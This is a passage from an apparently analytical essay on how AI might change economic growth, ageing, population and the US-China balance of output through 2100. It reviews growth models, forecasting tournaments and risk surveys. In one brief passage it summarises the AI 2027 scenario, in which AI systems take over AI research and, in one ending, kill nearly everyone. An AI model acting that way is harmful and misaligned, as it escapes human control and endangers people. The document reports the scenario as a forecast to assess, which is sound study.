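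The strength of the bottleneck is uncertain. Benjamin Jones bases his estimate on a study of how scientists with different abilities combine in teams, which may be a poor guide to how people combine with machines. He also points out that a computer now does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, likewise treat AI as a tool that helps scientists search, and expect it to help more in biology, which has plenty of data, than in physics.

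Bottlenecks limit the rest of the economy too. Jones and Tonetti calculate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that perfect automation of all the work software does today, about 2 per cent of GDP, would raise American output by at most 2 per cent in their preferred range. Perfect automation of all work done at a computer, a third of GDP, would raise it by less than a fifth.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti also simulate future growth with a model in which automation and research speed each other up. If AI continues the automation of the past seventy years, growth rises to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. It becomes unlimited before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

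In that faster case, growth explodes even if the population stops growing. In the slower case, lasting growth still depends on population growth, which Jones and Tonetti set at 1 per cent a year. The UN projects a much lower rate over the next fifty years, so if it is right, the slower scenario is probably too optimistic.

Other forecasters expect much faster growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold it back. The share of those tasks still left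 to people therefore matters more than how well machines do the rest, and nobody can yet say how fast that share will shrink.

### Automation in ageing countries

Automation could offset the economic effects of ageing long before machines do most research. In 2017 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found no sign that income per person grew more slowly in countries that aged faster after 1990. They proposed that a shortage of middle-aged workers makes firms automate. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022) they found that ageing explains more than a third of the differences between countries in the use of industrial robots. Germany, Japan and South Korea are ageing quickly and use many robots.

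Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and David Powell found a less comforting result by comparing American states. When the share of people over 60 rose by 10 per cent, income per person ended up 5.5 per cent lower, mostly because productivity grew more slowly. The results may differ partly because robots are used mainly in factories, while most Americans work in services. Ageing also raises demand for work that machines do badly, such as Jones and Tonetti's example of helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

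The size of the growth shortfall depends on how long people work. If the fall in the working-age share from 65 to 55 per cent in the earlier example takes thirty years, it lowers annual growth in income per person by about 0.55 percentage points, or by only about 0.17 points if people retire later.

Jones and Tonetti report that Acemoglu put the gain from AI over a decade at less than 0.1 points a year, too little to offset either loss, while Aghion and Bunel put it at 0.7 points, enough to offset both. These estimates date from 2024, when AI systems could do far fewer tasks than they can now, so the lower one in particular is probably out of date.

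Measured gains from AI are large in some jobs but small for the economy as a whole. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant helped customer support workers resolve about 15 per cent more problems an hour. If jobs that make up a tenth of the economy became 15 per cent more productive over ten years, that would add only 0.15 percentage points to annual growth in total output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from Jones's work. Growth may eventually speed up, but national statistics could show nothing unusual for years before it does.

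### Birth rates and lifespans

None of the population models described earlier includes AI, and researchers have barely measured its effect on births. The closest evidence concerns industrial robots. Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella found in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* that American regions with more robots had more divorce and fewer births within marriage, but enough additional births outside marriage that overall fertility did not change. Anna Matysiak and colleagues found that in European regions, robots tended to lower fertility where people were poorer and less educated, and to raise it where they were better off.

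Even the direction of AI's effect on birth rates is unclear. If AI replaces a parent's job, the parent gives up less income by staying home with a child, but the family also has less money. If AI makes everyone much richer, people could work less and have more time for children, but birth rates in rich countries fell as incomes rose and working hours shrank. AI companions might also replace some human partners, though nobody has shown an effect on births.

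AI could change death rates more. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress a century of medical progress into five to ten years and perhaps double the human lifespan. Benjamin Jones answers that even millions of AI geniuses couldn't speed up research tenfold unless computers could do at least half of the tasks humans do. This limit probably applies to medicine, because researchers would still have to wait to see whether patients live longer.

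Even so, the effect on population could be large. By the UN's figures, about 4 billion of the people alive today will have died by 2076. If new treatments prevented a quarter of those deaths, there would be about a billion more people than the UN expects, nearly all of them over 50.

Longer lives would delay a decline in population but not prevent it. Doubling the average lifespan eventually doubles the number of people alive for a given number of births. But if each generation is a quarter smaller than the one before, births halve in about 70 years and cancel the gain. Charles Jones mentions that ending death altogether could let the population grow despite low fertility. That holds in his model because people have children at any age. If nobody died but women still had their children by about 45, each generation would be smaller than the last, and the population would level off at four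 times the size of the first generation.

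## Great-power forecasts that include AI

Goldman Sachs's economists assume steady technological progress in their projection to 2075, so AI can neither speed up growth nor favour one country in it. Benzell and colleagues, whose two projections for China and the United States in 2075 appeared earlier, also ran their model with AI. Their study is a useful test case because it combines population, growth and AI in one calculation and lets a reader change one assumption at a time.

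### Seventeen regions and two ways to produce

The model groups more than 150 countries, with 99 per cent of the world's people, into 17 regions. The United States, China, India and Russia are each a separate region. In each region people work, save, retire and die at the rates the UN projects, and workers have low, middle or high skills. Governments tax them to pay for pensions. Companies everywhere make the same product, and capital moves freely to wherever it earns the most. A computer searches for the wages and interest rates at which supply equals demand in every region and year.

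Each year, every region chooses between two production methods. One is the method it used in 2017. The other is the frontier method, which relies more on capital and highly skilled workers and less on everyone else. The region picks whichever gives more output. With only one kind of worker, and leaving productivity aside, the choice depends on

output per worker = k^α

where k is capital per worker and α is capital's share of income. Suppose α is 0.35 in the old method and 0.60 in the frontier one. A rich region with k = 4 produces 1.62 per worker with the old method and 2.30 with the frontier method, so switching raises output by 41 per cent. A poor region with k = 0.5 produces 0.78 with the old method and 0.66 with the frontier one, so it loses 16 per cent by switching.

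AI enters the model only through α, which rises in the frontier method until 2050 and then stays constant. Benzell and colleagues use three speeds for this rise. Capital's share of American income was 34 per cent in 2017. By 2050 it reaches 37 per cent if the trend since 1980 continues, 44 per cent with "accelerating AI" and 60 per cent with "transformative AI".

The United States has high wages, so it adopts the frontier method immediately at all three speeds. China has lower wages, so it does not adopt the method until 2024 if the trend continues, 2037 with accelerating AI and 2042 with transformative AI. India, Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa do not adopt it this century.

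### How the ranking changes

The table gives each country's percentage share of world output. The model starts with China's and America's economies equal in size in 2017, which was true only at purchasing power parity (PPP).

| Population figures | AI | US, 2075 | China, 2075 | US, 2100 | China, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN 2017 | trend continues | 12.4 | 22.6 | 11.2 | 25.6 |
| UN 2024 | trend continues | 14.3 | 16.7 | 14.4 | 14.9 |
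| UN 2024, no US immigration | trend continues | — | — | 9.2 | 15.9 |
| UN 2024, low fertility | trend continues | 15.0 | 15.3 | 16.5 | 11.3 |
| UN 2024 | accelerating | 16.7 | 17.0 | 16.7 | 16.0 |
| UN 2024 | transformative | 26.2 | 16.9 | 25.3 | 16.9 |
| UN 2017 | transformative | 22.9 | 23.1 | 20.3 | 29.5 |

Seven years of revisions to population figures lowered China's projected share of world output in 2100 by more than ten percentage points. Projected output per worker hardly changes, so nearly all of the drop comes from having fewer workers. The revisions also raise China's projected payroll tax for pensions in 2100 from 28 to 38 per cent of wages.

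Transformative AI would return the United States to roughly its 1950 share of world output. The study's conclusion gives 26.7 per cent for 2100, but its tables show that figure for 2050. The result also depends on the population figures. In the last row, which uses the older ones, China is level with the United States in 2075 and well ahead by 2100 despite transformative AI.

Most of the early American gain comes at other countries' expense. In 2050, transformative AI makes the American economy 90 per cent larger than it would otherwise be, but the world economy only 2 per cent larger. Output outside the United States is 13 per cent lower, because capital moves to the places that use it most intensively.

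The American gain from the newer population figures is less solid than China's loss. The model's version of the UN's 2017 projections has 374 million Americans in 2100, but a table in the same study, taken directly from the UN, gives 447 million. The UN's newer projection is 421 million, so the UN lowered its American figure while the model's rose. With 447 million Americans, each producing as much as in the model, the US share under the older figures would be about 13 per cent instead of 11.2, and more than half of the rise to 14.4 would disappear. The model's figures for China's population are close to the UN's in both versions.

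### What the American lead depends on

The model gives the United States a permanent lead in productivity. China's total factor productivity (TFP) rises from 37 per cent of the American level in 2017 to 76 per cent in 2100, and AI changes neither country's path. Free movement of capital makes this gap matter more, because the more productive country also attracts more machines. In a model of this kind,

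output per worker = constant × TFP^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

With α at 0.60 the exponent is 2.5, so a country with 76 per cent of American productivity produces only half as much per worker as America (0.76^2.5). If China closed the productivity gap, its output would double relative to America's, and in the transformative case its economy would be about a third larger than America's in 2100 instead of a third smaller. The two economies would be the same size if Chinese productivity reached about 89 per cent of the American level.

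No one can forecast that difference over 75 years. Benzell and colleagues took their productivity paths from projections by Müller and colleagues, who found that the ratio of the two countries' incomes per person could easily double or halve within fifty years.

The model also covers little of what most people mean by an AI race. Every region in it can use a frontier method, and the United States adopts it early because its labour is expensive, not because it has the best AI companies. The model's long wait before China adopts looks doubtful, since Chinese factories already install about half of the world's new industrial robots. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, puts the lead of American AI firms over Chinese ones at only seven months. It attributes part of that lead to American export controls, and warns that a decision to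 sell China powerful chips could add two to three years' worth of growth to its AI computing power in 2026 alone. Analysts disagree about whether such leads last. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the view that rivals quickly imitate breakthroughs with the view that catching up will become slower and more expensive.

The assumption that capital moves freely matters almost as much. If present trends in automation continue, Americans would own $297 trillion of assets in 2100, but companies in the United States would use $647 trillion of capital, so foreigners would own more than half of it. China would own $1,046 trillion of assets and use $714 trillion at home. Much of America's output would therefore depend on Chinese savers being willing and allowed to invest in their country's main rival.

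By a rough calculation, if a financial split forced each country to rely on its own savings, and all its wealth counted as capital, American output in 2100 would be about 25 per cent lower (0.46^0.37) and Chinese output about 17 per cent higher. China's economy would then be 60 per cent larger than America's. Americans would probably save more once capital became scarce, which would reduce the gap. In the transformative case, capital matters more, and the same loss of capital would cut American output by 37 per cent.

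Foreign ownership also affects which country is richer, because some of what the United States produces goes abroad as profits and interest. National income subtracts those payments. If present trends continue, China would still lead on that measure in 2100, with 15.6 per cent of the world total to the United States' 13.6 per cent.

The other large assumption is the UN's population figures, whose errors could favour either China or the United States. The UN expects China's total fertility rate to rise from 1.10 in 2050 to 1.38 in 2100. If the UN again overestimates fertility in low-fertility countries, China does worse, as in the low-fertility row. But the UN also assumes net immigration to the United States of about 1.3 million people a year. Without immigration after 2025, the American population falls to 268 million in 2100 and the economy is 39 per cent smaller. Halving immigration would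 leave the United States with very roughly 12 per cent of world output. Benzell and colleagues think the UN may well lower its immigration figure because of current American policy.

The experiment removes the migrants from the United States without adding them to the countries they would have left, so it overstates the loss to the world and slightly understates America's relative decline. The model also keeps births, deaths and migration the same whether AI advances slowly or quickly.

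### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In this model, even transformative AI leaves the United States with about a quarter of world output. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, considers an outcome in which the leading AI country produces more than 99 per cent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

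The argument depends on growth that keeps accelerating. If two economies both double every year and one is seven months ahead, the leader stays 1.5 times as large. Suppose instead that the leader's economy doubles in 12 months, then 6, then 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, and its rival follows the same path seven months later. The leader is again 1.5 times as large after its first doubling, but 19 times as large after its sixth, less than a year later. The gap widens because the leader's economy grows by a larger factor in each successive seven-month period, while its rival remains seven months behind.

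In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson also argues that accelerating growth would not be new. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but growth in world output accelerated over the previous 10,000. For most of that time, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. Machines that can replace workers could restart it, because a growing economy can always build more machines.

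Benzell and colleagues get such a different answer because AI in their model shifts income from workers to capital but does not improve technology. Davidson's result depends on AI improving technology and on those improvements staying in the leading country for a while. Even then, Forethought, the research organisation that published the argument, concludes that the leader would outgrow everyone else only if it tried hard to. If it sold its technology abroad or let other countries copy it, they would grow faster too.

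Davidson also leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks that even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The commenter expects copying to become harder, since a company staffed by AI systems has few employees whom a rival could recruit as spies. That last condition would be hard to meet, because rivals about to lose all their influence would have a strong reason to act early, and they control supplies that the leader needs.

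Military versions of the argument need a smaller lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that without international controls, superpowers will probably race for AI that gives an overwhelming advantage, and that one state could gain unchallengeable dominance as a result. That conclusion assumes that such AI is possible and that diplomacy fails.

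Other analysts expect power to spread out. Chatham House (2026), the British policy institute, thinks rising defence spending and fear of depending on foreign technology may give smaller powers a chance to catch up, which may make the AI industry multipolar and fragmented. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, told the interviewer Rodriguez that AI takes up only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. He sees the rivalry with China more as a competition over which military can adopt the technology than as an arms race.

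### Scenarios with politics in them

Scenario writers try to describe how technology and politics will affect each other. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI systems take over AI research while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI. In one ending the race continues and AI systems kill nearly everyone, and in the other American developers slow down and people keep control of AI.

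It is too early to judge the scenario's main claims, but Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked its nearer ones, along with those in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. The 2021 essay correctly forecast that chatbots would become agents that write notes to themselves, and it forecast the size of the largest training run in 2024 well. It also forecast a large surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, but neither happened to the extent described. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are roughly on track, according to Nardo, but its forecast that China would centralise its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026 has failed, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other.

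Nardo's explanation is that computing power and test scores follow smooth trends, while political decisions don't. The evidence is thin because it covers only two works with the same lead author, who did some of the grading himself. But it fits the longer record, in which forecasters predicted population better than borders and alliances.

Political events could also change the technology forecasts. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over Taiwan would almost certainly slow AI, because the island makes most of the world's advanced chips. It cites an estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up, and a much more pessimistic one that chip production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. It is unclear whether China or the United States would lose more.

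Many experts see such a war as a real possibility. The Atlantic Council surveyed about 450 geopolitics experts, and Semafor reports that 70 per cent expected conflict over Taiwan, up from 65 per cent a year earlier. Most also expected China to have overtaken the United States economically by 2036. To do so at market exchange rates, China would have to gain on the United States at a pace it last reached in the 2010s.

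### If adoption sets the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect it to affect the world more slowly than in most AI scenarios, because people and organisations need time to change.

They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and tasks whose results aren't. AI systems have improved very quickly at the first kind. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This matters for Davidson's argument, because accelerating growth needs AI that can do research from start to finish. But the experiment used 2026 systems, and a fifty-year forecast has to allow for much better ones.

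In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its spread to take decades. In Benzell and colleagues' model, by contrast, a whole region switches to the frontier method in the first year that it is profitable. If only half of the American economy had switched by 2050, the gain from transformative AI would be about half as large, and the American share of world output would be roughly 20 per cent instead of 27.

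Slow adoption would give the advantage to whichever great power reorganises its companies, hospitals and armed forces fastest. That speed depends on institutions, which are hard to project, and the scores that Goldman Sachs once gave them predicted growth poorly.

### What forecasters expect from AI by 2100

Some forecasters think AI could kill a large part of humanity, which no population projection allows for. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, collected forecasts of such risks from 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The organiser published the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

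The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 per cent and of human extinction through AI at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster put them at about 2 per cent and 0.4 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. In a later exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent.

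Nobody can score those answers until 2100, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have now been settled. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to four AI results that have since happened. Three are scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY). The fourth is AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

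| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. All four results probably happened because AI improved faster than people expected, so the evidence is closer to a single result that the experts thought two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would be 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'.

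The experts may also have been more optimistic about technology. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about risks to 2100, so the early results don't show which group to trust about catastrophe.

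The institute now also surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. Its spring 2026 forecasts, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, bear on any projection to the 2070s. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80 per cent gives rough overall chances of 20, 40 and 60 per cent. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Other methods often give earlier dates, many of them in the 2030s, according to a summary of RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

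The panel's short-range forecasts have again been too cautious. The median expert expected AI to first complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success in about 2030. Before the survey closed, the best model could already complete tasks of about three hours. METR, which measures this, reported in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace also holds at 80 per cent success, AI passed eight hours in the autumn of 2026.

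In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, depending on how fast AI improves before 2030. These are the median expert's answers:

| Progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts also gave a 25 per cent chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Such a shift would change alliances as well as rankings.

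The answer format can change very small probabilities like these by orders of magnitude. In an earlier survey by the institute, people who answered in per cent gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of human extinction by 2100, while people who answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of about 1 in 15 million.

### Three ways to use a fifty-year forecast

If AI changes how economies grow, it will cause a structural break, after which past economic relationships will be a poor guide to the future. Forecasters disagree about how to use projections for the 2070s when there is a substantial chance of such a break before then.

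One answer is to keep the projection as a baseline. American growth per person changed surprisingly little over 150 years despite two world wars, electricity and computers, and forecasters who expected each new technology to break the trend would usually have been wrong. In the tournament, extending the trend was at least as accurate as the individual forecasters. A baseline is also needed to estimate the effect of AI. Benzell and colleagues' estimate that transformative AI adds 90 per cent to American output depends on a projection without it. Much of a baseline would hold even if the trend broke, since about 4 billion of the people the UN expects in 2076 are already alive.

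By the panel's figures, a projection to the 2070s without AGI is now more likely to be wrong than right, at least for economic output. Readers nevertheless treat such a baseline as the most likely future, which means taking a position on AI that most experts reject.

Another answer is to make the projection one of several scenarios and give each a probability. If an analyst gives a 40 per cent chance to the continuing trend and 30 per cent each to accelerating and transformative AI, then on Benzell and colleagues' figures for 2075 the United States has a 30 per cent chance of being far ahead of China, and China has a 70 per cent chance of being ahead by a small margin. These probabilities are more useful than the weighted average American share of 18.6 per cent, which doesn't match any of the three scenarios. The analyst can also change the weights as evidence arrives. Assuming a linear rise,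 transformative AI would raise capital's share of American income to about 41 per cent by 2026, and statisticians can check whether it has.

Interest rates offer another check on the transformative case, in which the real rate, after inflation, reaches 7.4 per cent in 2050, against 2.8 per cent if the trend continues. Economists cited by Benzell and colleagues argue that if investors expected such growth, they would already be borrowing against it and pushing up long-term rates. But investors may be as wrong about AI as the tournament's forecasters were.

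The weights are the weak point of this approach, because nobody has a record of accurate fifty-year forecasts to justify them and experts' views of AI shifted noticeably within nine months. The scenarios may also leave out what actually happens. None of the versions above includes a war over Taiwan, a country that outgrows all others or a catastrophe, and because the weights add up to 100 per cent, they leave no probability for these outcomes.

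The last answer is to stop using such forecasts beyond about a decade. On the panel's figures, there is about a four-in-five chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2039, but only a two-in-five chance that it will not have arrived by 2065. Forecasters can use past errors to estimate how wrong a projection may be, but only until a break of that kind. After it, a range based on those errors will look more precise than it is. Even without AI, forecasts of political events are weak over decades, as Tetlock's border questions showed.

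Refusing to forecast fifty years ahead is the most cautious position, and it suits rankings of great powers much better than population. Its drawback is that governments make decisions with effects that last fifty years whether or not anyone forecasts. A state that orders a submarine in 2026 may still be using it in the 2060s, and a country that admits a million young immigrants a year will have a different age structure in 2076. A planner who refuses to look that far ahead will usually assume, without saying so, that the world will stay much as it is.
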